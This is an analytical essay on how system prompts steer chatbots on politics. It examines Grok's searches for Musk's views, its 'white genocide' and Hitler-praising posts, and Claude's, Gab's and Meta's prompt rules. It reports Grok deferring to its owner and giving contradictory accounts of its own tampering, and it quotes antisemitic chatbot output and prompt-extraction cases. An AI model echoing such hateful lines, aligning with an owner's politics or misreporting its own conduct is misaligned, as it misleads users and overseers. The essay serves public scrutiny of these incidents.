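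He first checked whether Grok's instructions included consulting Musk. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned doing so. The prompt's rule about representing all parties gave Grok a reason to search on a contested question, but didn't direct it to Musk's account.

The best clue came when Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one" in the question. Grok ran three web searches and two X searches, then gave a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides, despite being asked for one word. In another user's test of the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". Willison concluded that the model could identify itself as Grok, built by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner, so when asked for its opinion it searched for opinions linked to that identity. He thought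 this behaviour was probably unintended.

Other tests fitted this explanation. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a reasoning trace: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when they asked about the best type of mango. The few published runs do not show how often the searches happened or changed the answer.

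xAI responded in two steps. On 13 July a comment in its prompt stated that taking preferences from its developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. On 15 July the company gave much the same explanation as Willison: asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

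A related problem had arisen when Grok was asked its surname. Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found a meme about the antisemitic posts it had made earlier that month. xAI therefore instructed Grok in July not to search for information about its identity. The instruction, which Willison (2025) quotes, also stated that third-party sources on the subject "cannot be trusted".

xAI also planned to fix the model, which suggests it did not think the prompt was the whole cause. Training may have made Grok more inclined to defer to its maker, and neither explanation rules that out. But the episode shows that even a plain line like "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" can act as an instruction about which sources to trust once the model can search. The original prompt did not mention Musk, so checking it for his name would not have helped anyone predict the searches. The correction added his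 name in a line meant to stop them.

### Source rules at Anthropic

Reliable copies of other companies' rules about sources are scarce, but two of Anthropic's prompts direct its models to the company's own pages. In October 2025 Willison intercepted the prompt for Claude Code, which told the model to fetch Anthropic's documentation when users asked about the tool. This rule makes sense for software, because the maker's documentation is usually the most accurate.

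The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a similar rule about a political event. When users ask about the 2026 export controls, Claude points them to Anthropic's statement for more detail. Unlike xAI's February instruction, the rule doesn't exclude critical sources, but Anthropic's statement is the only source named in the prompt.

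## Instructions about what to say on a named topic

A company can also use the prompt to tell its chatbot what to say about a particular subject. Some of these instructions are factual notices, which supply information the model lacks or tends to get wrong. Others dictate a position on a disputed matter. In the voting-age example, "Parliament passed the voting-age bill on 3 March" would be a notice, and "A lower voting age is good for democracy" would be a dictated position. The best-known case of a dictated position is the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, although xAI never published the altered text in full.

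### Grok and "white genocide"

According to xAI, the change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025 and affected the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. That day the bot began bringing up claims of a genocide against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then added comments about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm another player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. Others who got such replies had asked about a picture of a dog, a cartoon or a landscape. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*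 (2025) reports that when users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject of South Africa.

Days earlier, the Trump administration had resettled a group of white Afrikaners in the United States, and Trump had defended the decision by repeating the genocide claim. VentureBeat notes that journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute that claim. Musk had promoted similar ideas himself. Grok did not always endorse the claim outright. In the reply about the salary, it called the claim "highly debated" and then set out the arguments for it. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

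xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted a statement blaming an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company wrote that the change violated its policies and had circumvented its review process for prompt edits. It made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. It did so for about six months.
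- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

These remedies mainly protect against an employee acting alone. xAI already had a review process, and someone got around it, so the second promise depends on how hard the new checks are to bypass, and the company gave no details about them. A monitoring team would quickly notice a bot that discusses South African farms under baseball posts, but it could easily miss a slanted answer to a question about South Africa. Review would not stop a change that the company's leaders wanted, and publication would reveal such a change only if the public copy matched the deployed prompt.

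### What xAI confirmed and what others inferred

xAI confirmed when the change happened, which bot it affected and that it was a change to the prompt. It didn't name the topic, although the replies leave little doubt about it. It didn't name the author either. Newsday (2025) attributed the change to "an employee at xAI", which goes further than the company's wording, though the promise about employees points the same way. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person could get such access. The prompts that the company put on GitHub held mostly technical instructions, and heise found no sign in them of an attempt to influence content.

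The most widely circulated wording came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted a conversation in which the bot produced what it presented as its verbatim instructions. Futurism quotes the text, which directed Grok to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real", to acknowledge that the issue was complex, and to make sure its responses reflected this view, "even if the query is unrelated".

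This text fits the behaviour well, since Grok called the issue complex and raised it under unrelated posts. But a model could also have composed such a text by working backwards from its own replies. Grok could draw on outside descriptions of the problem too, since in a separate conversation that Futurism reproduced, it cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it.

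Grok's other accounts of the incident conflict, so they are unreliable evidence of what happened. Its first explanation was that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). A later reply denied that there had been any directive and attributed the behaviour to "an over-weighted subset of training data" (quoted in The Present Age, 2025), which contradicts xAI's statement. After xAI published that statement, Grok attributed the incident to a "rogue employee", although xAI had not identified a culprit. Tufekci's text is probably close to the gist of the change, but nobody at xAI has confirmed its wording, including the phrase about unrelated queries.

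### How a topic instruction spills into other answers

If that phrase was in the prompt, Grok was simply obeying it. But an instruction can spill into unrelated answers without any such phrase.

The model receives the whole system prompt in every conversation, including instructions on subjects that haven't come up, so it has to infer from the wording whether each one applies. Most instructions in a typical prompt, such as "be concise", apply to every reply. An instruction about South Africa that states no condition can look as if it does too, and the model's training makes it likely to follow the operator's instructions.

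An instruction's verb also affects whether a model has to raise the topic to comply. In a conversation about baseball, a model can follow "treat this claim as true" without mentioning the claim. If the instruction is "make sure your responses reflect this view", a reply that covers only baseball seems not to comply. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, xAI's engineers could also have tainted unrelated answers by accident if they had given Grok false information that the violence was real.

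Stating when an instruction applies reduces the risk that a chatbot will follow it in the wrong conversations. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, for instance, includes guidance on doses of children's medicine, but only for cases where the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child. Without that limit, Claude might ask an adult with a headache for a child's weight.

Limiting an instruction to relevant questions changes when it affects the answers, but doesn't make their content fairer. If Grok's instruction had read "when asked about South Africa, accept this narrative as real", users asking about baseball would have noticed nothing. People who asked about South Africa would still have received a slanted answer, and outsiders might have needed to compare answers from before and after the change to detect it. The actual change was discovered within hours because it also affected answers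 to unrelated questions.

### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

On 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources", then wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because numbers could be manipulated for political ends. It also condemned the genocide in the same reply. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes the exchange. The evidence for the six million figure is extensive, and doubting that figure is a familiar form of Holocaust denial.

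This reply is usually attributed to the unauthorised change of 14 May as well. Members of Congress attributed that explanation to xAI in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). But the company's statement of 15 May didn't mention the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether there was a link. Mediaite quotes an explanation from Grok itself, which wrote the next day that the change had made it "question mainstream narratives". Grok was again inconsistent, describing its Holocaust answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" in another reply quoted by Futurism.

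The timing also makes it less likely that the altered text caused the Holocaust reply. The South Africa replies had stopped within hours on Wednesday, which suggests that xAI had already removed the text before the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. The lines that Tufekci extracted, as Futurism quotes them, are only about South Africa.

Grok's ordinary prompt is another possible cause. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the version xAI published after the incident described Grok as "extremely skeptical". That version also included the line against deferring blindly to mainstream authority. A model that applied those instructions to a well-established historical statistic could produce a similar answer. The Decoder considered the reply a possible side effect of the May change, and by 21 May it found Grok using mainstream academic sources on both subjects. If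 the ordinary prompt caused the reply, xAI had approved the text responsible, and it would be wrong to blame a rogue edit.

### Claude's notice about the 2024 election

Anthropic's published prompts contain factual notices on two political subjects, one of which is the 2024 US presidential election. In the 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tells the model that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris and took office on 20 January 2025. Claude may share this if someone asks about the election, but it "does not mention this information unless it is relevant to the user’s query".

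Without the notice, Claude tended to deny that Trump was president. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to the model's knowledge cutoff and its training on information about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The model could therefore mistake a user's mention of President Trump for a repetition of that claim.

Both models should have seen the election result in training, since Opus 4's cutoff was the end of January 2025, after the inauguration, and Opus 4.6's was the end of May 2025. The cutoff alone therefore does not explain the problem. Training data usually contains less about the last few months before a cutoff than about earlier events, because people keep writing about an event for years. The notice probably did more to correct a mistaken tendency in the models' answers than to supply missing information.

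Anthropic left the election notice out of the prompt for Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026 with a cutoff of January 2026. The notice was still in Opus 4.6's prompt that autumn (Anthropic, 2026). The cutoff does not fully predict which models get the notice. Opus 4.5 has the same stated cutoff as Opus 4.6, but neither of the two dated versions of its prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) includes the notice. Opus 4.5 may have handled the question better, or the notice may have been in a version of the prompt that Anthropic does not publish.

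Even a plain fact of this kind can become outdated. The notice's description of Trump as "the current president" will eventually be wrong if Anthropic leaves it in an old model's prompt. This is less of a problem for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic also tells it to warn users that its information about officeholders may be out of date.

### Claude's notice about export controls

The notice about the June 2026 export controls in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 is harder to judge, because Anthropic was a party to the dispute. Anthropic kept the same wording in all three versions of the prompt published from July to November 2026.

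It states that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended access to both on 12 June to comply with the Department of Commerce's controls. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. All of this happened after Opus 5's cutoff at the end of May.

Anthropic normally tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after its cutoff unless it can search. The notice makes an exception for the events of the suspension. If someone asks about them, Claude "confirms them accurately and matter-of-factly". Willison (2026) read this as a way to stop Claude from giving incorrect answers about the episode, which is reasonable, since a customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June would be badly served by a chatbot that denied it.

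Outside reporting supports the main facts. Kahn reported the shutdown the same night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Willison (2026) preserved Anthropic's 30 June post announcing that it had received notice that the order was lifted and would begin restoring access the next day.

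The notice leaves out the details of the dispute, which appear nowhere else in the prompt. The government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. According to RANE (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5 and raised concern in the White House about China.

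Claude refers users to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which, as it stood in June, argued for one side. The company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It described the jailbreak as narrow and the software flaws found with it as minor, already known and discoverable with other public models. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, and called the order a probable "misunderstanding".

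Anthropic wants "a fair, accurate account" with no personal opinion. Claude cannot do that very well with search switched off, because the notice gives it the dates and a link but none of the government's reasons. The facts in the notice are neutral, but the suggested reading favours Anthropic. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence on the government's reasons and a link to an independent report. To its credit, the company also kept its own complaints out of the notice, and it tells Claude to look for newer information whenever it can search.

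The prompt for Fable 5.1, whose knowledge cutoff is the end of June 2026, has no such notice, which fits the idea that the notice supplies missing knowledge. The prompt for Opus 4.7 doesn't fit this idea, because Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the company updated it in October and November to add newer products but never included the export controls. Unless it can search, Opus 4.7 should therefore answer that it can't verify the suspension.

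### Gab's list of beliefs

In 2024 Gab, a far-right social network, launched a platform with 91 chatbot characters, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default chatbot, Arya, produced a list of beliefs when asked in ways designed to reveal its instructions. The list included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated," along with statements that Arya was against vaccines, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 US election had been rigged.

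This prompt was extracted from the model, so it may not match the actual instructions. Several of Gab's chatbots questioned the reality of the Holocaust, which supports its authenticity. Gab later brought Arya to X, where from July 2025 users could tag it in posts and get a reply, as they could with Grok, and it produced tens of thousands of responses, according to Blue Square Alliance's *Gab AI*. Arya may have had different instructions by then.

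### Telling a notice from a dictated position

The instructions "Donald Trump is the current president" and "You believe the 2020 election was rigged" both tell a model what to accept on a political subject, and both may override what it would otherwise answer. A defender of Gab could fairly argue that Anthropic also tells its model what to believe. But public records confirm the line about Trump's presidency and contradict the one about the 2020 election. A reader has to check sources outside the prompt to see this, because the grammar of the instructions doesn't show it.

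It also matters what the model should do with contrary evidence. A company that wants to supply a fact has no reason to object if the model checks it or finds something newer, but one that dictates a position has to tell the model, in effect, to keep to it despite such evidence.

| Instruction | When it applies | What the model receives | Do independent records support it? | Treatment of other evidence |
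|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2024 election | When relevant | The result and the date of the inauguration | Yes | Claude warns that facts about officeholders may be out of date |
| Claude, export controls | When asked | Four dates and a link | Yes, for the main events | Claude checks for newer information; the only link is to Anthropic |
| Grok, South Africa (extracted, unconfirmed) | In every reply, even unrelated ones | A disputed claim to accept as real | No; courts and journalists dispute it | Grok acknowledges complexity but keeps the view |
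| Arya (extracted) | No condition in the reported lines | A list of beliefs | No | No provision in the reported lines |

An accurate passage can still be unfair, because a company can choose which true facts to include. Suppose the operator in the voting-age example adds only that young Austrians turned out in large numbers, and that this is true. The model's only evidence then favours one side. Anthropic does something milder in the Opus 5 prompt. To explain why some questions meant for Fable models go to Opus 5 instead, it gives Claude a passage from its own blog defending the safeguards and lets Claude quote it. The passage is advocacy, but Anthropic labels it as a quotation from the company, so Claude can present it to users as Anthropic's reasoning.

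A useful test for such selections is whether a well-informed opponent would accept the passage as an adequate summary. Harris's campaign could have accepted the election notice as written. The Commerce Department could probably accept the dates in the export-control notice, but could reasonably ask for a sentence explaining its own case and a second link.

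## Instructions about tone and political incorrectness

Some political instructions tell the chatbot to be blunt, funny or unafraid of causing offence, without naming a topic or dictating a position. The model has to interpret them for each question. In July 2025, two days after xAI published a system prompt line permitting politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. The company later blamed other lines, which it had never published, but neither set fully explains what Grok wrote.

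### What happened in July 2025

On 21 June, shortly after accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media", Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

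Grok's blunt replies that weekend didn't all lean the same way politically. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* describes a series of replies in which Grok partly blamed deaths in the Texas floods on cuts to weather services by Trump and Musk, and added "Facts over feelings". In another exchange it complained of "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood films. When a user asked whether a particular group was responsible, it named Jewish executives.

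At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines about media bias to its public repository, along with an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated".

The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". Grok claimed to recognise the account's owner in a screenshot from what appears to be an unrelated video, and said of the surname, "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what it meant, it replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added many stereotypes, according to Michigan Public. When another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." In a further reply, it described rounding people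 up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a character from a video game, and wrote violent rape narratives when users prompted it to.

xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and stopped the bot from posting on X by the evening, though users could still talk to Grok in private, as the California broadcaster KEYT reported. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The line soon returned. The Decoder dates its return to 15 July, and the prompt for Grok 4, released on 9 July, included a similar permission even while Grok 3's did not.

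### The lines that xAI blamed

On Saturday 12 July, xAI apologised and said that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had added "deprecated instructions" (old text no longer intended for use) to what the X bot received. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI found the culprits partly through ablation, which means removing pieces of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) preserved the list of three "operative lines":

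- One told Grok "You tell it like it is" and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response".
- The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and told Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise being engaging over its "core values". xAI said they also made Grok follow the views in earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

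Willison pointed out that these lines were missing from the public repository. Two days before xAI's statement, his best guess had been that the published lines were at fault. If xAI is right, even a careful reader of the published prompt had blamed the wrong text. The published and deprecated lines about political correctness are close in meaning, but only the published one requires evidence.

### Was the published line to blame?

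Early coverage focused on the published prompt because it was the only one available. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI's capabilities and dangers, compared it with the version from two months earlier. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always been further to the right than other chatbots and that the new prompt was more aggressive. He thought the new instructions explained Grok's apparent shift to the right.

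The article includes no test questions or scores, so Hansen's finding is an informed reading of two texts and doesn't measure how much Grok's answers changed. The article came out on the morning of 8 July and doesn't mention Grok's praise for Hitler. Hansen was explaining milder replies, such as the one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

The timing suggests that the published line was not the main cause of the Hitler posts. The line had been public for about 31 hours when the deprecated instructions went live, and the worst posts appeared after those instructions did. xAI also restored the line within about a week, which it would probably not have done if its own tests had implicated the line.

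The line may still have contributed to the earlier reply about Hollywood. Grok gave that reply before xAI published the line, but xAI updated its repository by hand, so the line could have been in use since Musk's announcement on Friday. In the reply, Grok wrote that "Critics substantiate" the influence of Jewish executives on films. This is an odd use of the verb, and it resembles the published line's condition that claims be substantiated. One word is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Grok following that instruction.

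### The deprecated lines and imitation

The deprecated lines fit the timing much better. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July was 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, which is about when, according to Czopek, Grok began calling its earlier posts "an unacceptable error". Ablation is also the right kind of experiment for identifying a harmful line. But xAI's explanation includes no counts from its experiments, and blaming old code was convenient for the company because it avoided blaming its model or an instruction it wanted to keep. The lines also can't explain the Hollywood reply, which came more than a day before the update.

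If the lines did cause the posts on 8 July, they probably did so largely by making Grok imitate the tone of other users' posts. Neo-Nazi accounts were goading the bot, and the question that produced the Hitler answer appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, celebrating Grok's behaviour. A model that reflects the tone of such a thread will write something hateful. Musk's comment about compliance supports this explanation, as does xAI's replacement prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the new prompt let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question.

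However, imitation doesn't easily explain the remark about the surname, because the Steinberg post attacked white children and didn't mention Jews. Unless someone earlier in the thread had made an antisemitic joke, Grok got the meme from its training or from posts it had retrieved.

### Ian Bicking's objection

The programmer Ian Bicking thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update. He argued that other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape with a system ...". Willison, who quoted him, added that if the edit had unlocked the behaviour, that would suggest xAI took a much looser approach to safety than other companies.

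Bicking's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of prompt. Gab's characters questioned the Holocaust, apparently because they were prompted to, although Gab may have chosen or trained a model that would comply. But his point is harder to dismiss when the change to the prompt is small. Gab's extracted prompt listed the beliefs its chatbot was supposed to hold, whereas xAI's three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler. Many companies instruct their chatbots to be engaging and to match the user's tone, and those chatbots don't praise Hitler as a result.

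Some evidence suggests that Grok's training made it easier to push. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes a project that taught the chatbot to be open to unproven ideas and not to be too cautious on subjects that might offend people. This was part of its post-training, in which human "tutors" shape a model's answers. The tutors' general instructions also stated that Grok should not impose an opinion confirming or denying a user's bias, so xAI was not simply training it to agree with extremists.

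After xAI removed the deprecated lines, a CNN correspondent showed that Grok 4 would still write antisemitic propaganda. She directed it to adopt a white nationalist tone, and it told readers to be careful around Jews, whom it called "the ultimate string-pullers". CNN repeated the experiment several times over several days, and by Sunday 13 July Grok no longer responded in the same way, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. The test shows that Grok 4 could easily be led to write such material, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the model's prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims.

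xAI's ablations can't answer Bicking either, because they changed the prompt and kept the model the same. They could show that a line set off the behaviour in Grok, but not whether it would have done so in a model with different training.

### How to separate the explanations

xAI could settle most of this with the posts that the bot answered on 8 July. It could have Grok 3 reply to each one many times, change one thing at a time and count the antisemitic replies.

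| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The full prompt of 8 July, with and without the published line | The published line's contribution |
| The same prompt, with and without the three deprecated lines | Whether xAI's account is right |
| The original threads and neutral posts on the same subjects | How far Grok was imitating users |
| Grok and other companies' models, all with the same prompt and threads | Whether Grok's training made it unusually easy to push |

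The causes may also have had a large effect only in combination. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are antisemitic when Grok receives both the deprecated lines and a hostile thread, but only 2 are with the lines alone and 3 with the thread alone. It would then make little sense to ask whether the lines or the users were to blame, because most of the antisemitic replies would depend on having both.

Outsiders can try the last comparison roughly, since the three lines are now public, but they can't reproduce the rest without the full deployed prompt. On the evidence so far, the deprecated lines probably triggered the posts of 8 July, and Grok's training probably explains why such ordinary wording was enough.

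### Grok's personas and Meta's suggested prompt

The prompts for Grok's characters, which xAI's website exposed in August 2025, loosen the model's restraint much more openly. One, quoted by 404 Media, begins by giving the model "an ELEVATED and WILD voice" and calling it "a crazy conspiracist". The character spends its time on the message board 4chan and watching Infowars, a conspiracy site, and has wild theories about "anything and everything". The prompt also includes the line "you sincerely believe you are correct" and an instruction to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. The prompt for a comedian character, quoted in MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*, calls for "insane ideas" and whatever else it takes to surprise people.

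These instructions are crude, but their general effect is easy to predict. A model that follows the first will produce conspiracy theories. Users who pick a conspiracy character have some warning of this, unlike people who tagged the ordinary Grok under a post on X. The persona is dangerous because the instruction to be sincere makes the model less likely to say that the theories are false.

Meta, by contrast, suggests a system prompt for developers using Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The prompt, published in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, ends its guidance on behaviour with "do not refuse political prompts. You can help users express their opinion." It also tells the model never to lecture people to be "nicer or more inclusive" and bans phrases such as "it's important to". Meta says it wants to reduce "false refusals", where a model declines a harmless request, and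 "preachy" language. It describes the prompt as a basic template to customise, so the page doesn't show what prompt any particular product used.

The line about political prompts is broad but clear about what should change. The model should engage and help users express their own opinions, and it should be rude only when the user asks for it. The template has no instruction for handling hateful opinions.

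An extracted prompt for Meta AI on WhatsApp, posted online as *whatsapp* and dated 18 August 2025, goes further. It tells the model to mirror the user's style "in an EXTREME way" and never to refuse requests, particularly political, sexual or "morally questionable" ones. Several sentences match Meta's published template, which makes the copy more credible.

This prompt resembles the Grok lines about tone, but it also states that the model is mirroring the user while "NOT taking on their identity or personality or point of view", and it forbids the model from offering political opinions of its own. xAI's three lines did not distinguish between copying how someone writes and adopting what they believe. Making that distinction explicit is useful, although a model can still fail to follow it, especially when another sentence tells it never to refuse.

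### Why a vague licence is hard to predict

A system prompt can permit a kind of answer without specifying which claims it covers. Suppose the company in the voting-age example adds "Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims." The chatbot might then answer that 16-year-olds are too ignorant to vote, or it might equally propose taking the vote away from people over 80. Both answers are politically incorrect, and the company has not indicated which one it wants, if either.

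A model has to interpret "politically incorrect" from whatever usually accompanies the phrase in its training data. When Musk asked for training material that was politically incorrect and factually true, many people sent him false claims, which shows what people associate with the phrase. A condition such as "well substantiated" helps only if the model judges evidence well, and xAI's prompt had also told the model to treat subjective views in the media as biased.

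By contrast, an instruction such as "When asked about the voting age, include evidence on how much 16-year-olds know about politics" has limited reach. A tester can ask 20 questions about the voting age, check the answers, and then ask about a few unrelated subjects to see whether the instruction affects those too. The vague instruction could affect answers on any subject, and on X its effect also depends on what strangers have written in the thread. Someone testing for bluntness would probably not have thought to ask the question that produced the Hitler answer.

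The New York Times's tests of Grok's old prompts on 41 questions show that xAI's edits to sources and tone had an uneven combined effect. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while those that moved left were mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData. One answer moved in the expected direction even though the instruction allowing politically incorrect claims was apparently absent by then. Grok had described the number of genders as "potentially infinite" on 8 July, but on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two, The Decoder reports.

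A precise instruction can still be unfair, as Gab's list of beliefs shows. But a company that wants a chatbot to be less cautious about giving offence can describe the behaviour it wants. It could write: "If good evidence supports a claim, state it even if some readers will find it offensive. Do not infer anything about a person from their surname, religion or race." The company would still need to test these instructions, but its testers would know what to look for.

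## Instructions to stay neutral and withhold opinions

xAI's July lines pushed Grok to be bolder about politics. Other companies tell their chatbots to hold back, which means setting out each side's arguments and keeping their own opinions out of the answer. Anthropic has published both its instructions and a test of the results, so Claude is the best-documented example. These instructions still involve political choices, because someone has to decide which questions count as contested and how much room a weak argument deserves.

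### Claude's rules in September 2026

The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 has a section of about 250 words on even-handedness. It begins with requests to explain, defend or write persuasively for a position. Claude should respond with "the best case its defenders would make" and present it as other people's case, even if Claude strongly disagrees. A user who asks for an essay against lowering the voting age to 16 should therefore get the arguments that opponents of the change use.

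Claude may turn down such a request as harmful only if the position is very extreme. Anthropic's examples are endangering children and targeted political violence. Under this permissive rule, someone who wants to end all immigration gets the same help as someone who wants open borders. A critic could fairly object that a polished argument for a cruel policy does damage regardless of who asked for it.

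Claude must then end the piece with opposing views or disputes about the facts, "even for positions it agrees with". The rule covers empirical claims as well as political ones and makes no exception for settled questions. Read literally, it would require Claude to add a paragraph for the other side to an essay arguing that vaccines do not cause autism. A sensible model would use that paragraph to explain why scientists reject the link, but the rule does not require this.

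Anthropic also wants Claude to be "cautious about sharing personal opinions on currently contested political topics". Claude can decline to share its opinions without denying that it has any, as a person might at work, and give a fair and accurate overview of the existing positions. But it can be hard to tell which topics are contested. Sixteen-year-olds can already vote in Austria, for example, while other countries are still debating whether to allow it, so Claude has to decide whether to treat the question as settled or open for an Austrian user. Its decision will help either the side that has won or the side that wants to reopen the question.

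The prompt for Claude Opus 5 complicates this rule by letting Claude name a candidate who fits the views a user has described. Matching a candidate to a user's views is not strictly giving an opinion, but a voter who reads "candidate B fits your views best" may not see much difference.

Under the last rule, Claude should treat moral and political questions as sincere however the user phrases them, but it can refuse to give a yes-or-no or one-word answer on a contested issue or figure and explain why. For example, Claude could decline Jeremy Howard's request for a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine. But some questions about contested figures have short, correct answers, such as whether a senator voted for a bill, and a model that applied the rule too broadly could surround a simple "yes" with unnecessary context.

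Two further rules affect political humour. In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of jokes that rely on stereotypes, "including of majority groups", which answers the complaint that it will mock some groups but not others. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. This second rule treats politicians of all parties alike, but it also rules out a good deal of satire, which is mostly aimed at people in power.

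### What changed after November 2025

Anthropic announced an earlier version of these rules on 13 November 2025, four months after a US executive order against "woke AI" in government purchasing. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six aims and says the latest system prompt update included instructions to follow them. One aim was for Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Fortune (2025) judged that the effort went well beyond typical marketing language.

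The list summarises the rules rather than quoting them, so a rule that looks new in 2026 may already have been in the 2025 prompt.

| Subject | Anthropic's summary, November 2025 | Prompt for Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Avoid unsolicited political opinions | Be cautious about opinions on contested topics; no need to deny having them |
| Arguing a case | Give the best case for most viewpoints | Give the best case for all but very extreme positions, framed as other people's |
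| Opposing views | Represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus | Add opposing views or factual disputes after any persuasive piece |
| Wording | Prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible | No rule |
| Short answers | Not mentioned | Claude may decline a yes-or-no or one-word answer |

The most important change is to the rule on opposing views. In the 2025 summary, Claude had to offer several perspectives only where there was no consensus, so the rule didn't cover settled scientific questions. The 2026 wording for persuasive writing drops that condition.

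The missing rule on wording could matter too, because the choice between "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" may shape a chatbot's answer more than a closing paragraph about the other side does. Anthropic may have dropped the rule because newer models choose neutral terms without it, or moved it to one of the unpublished versions of the prompt.

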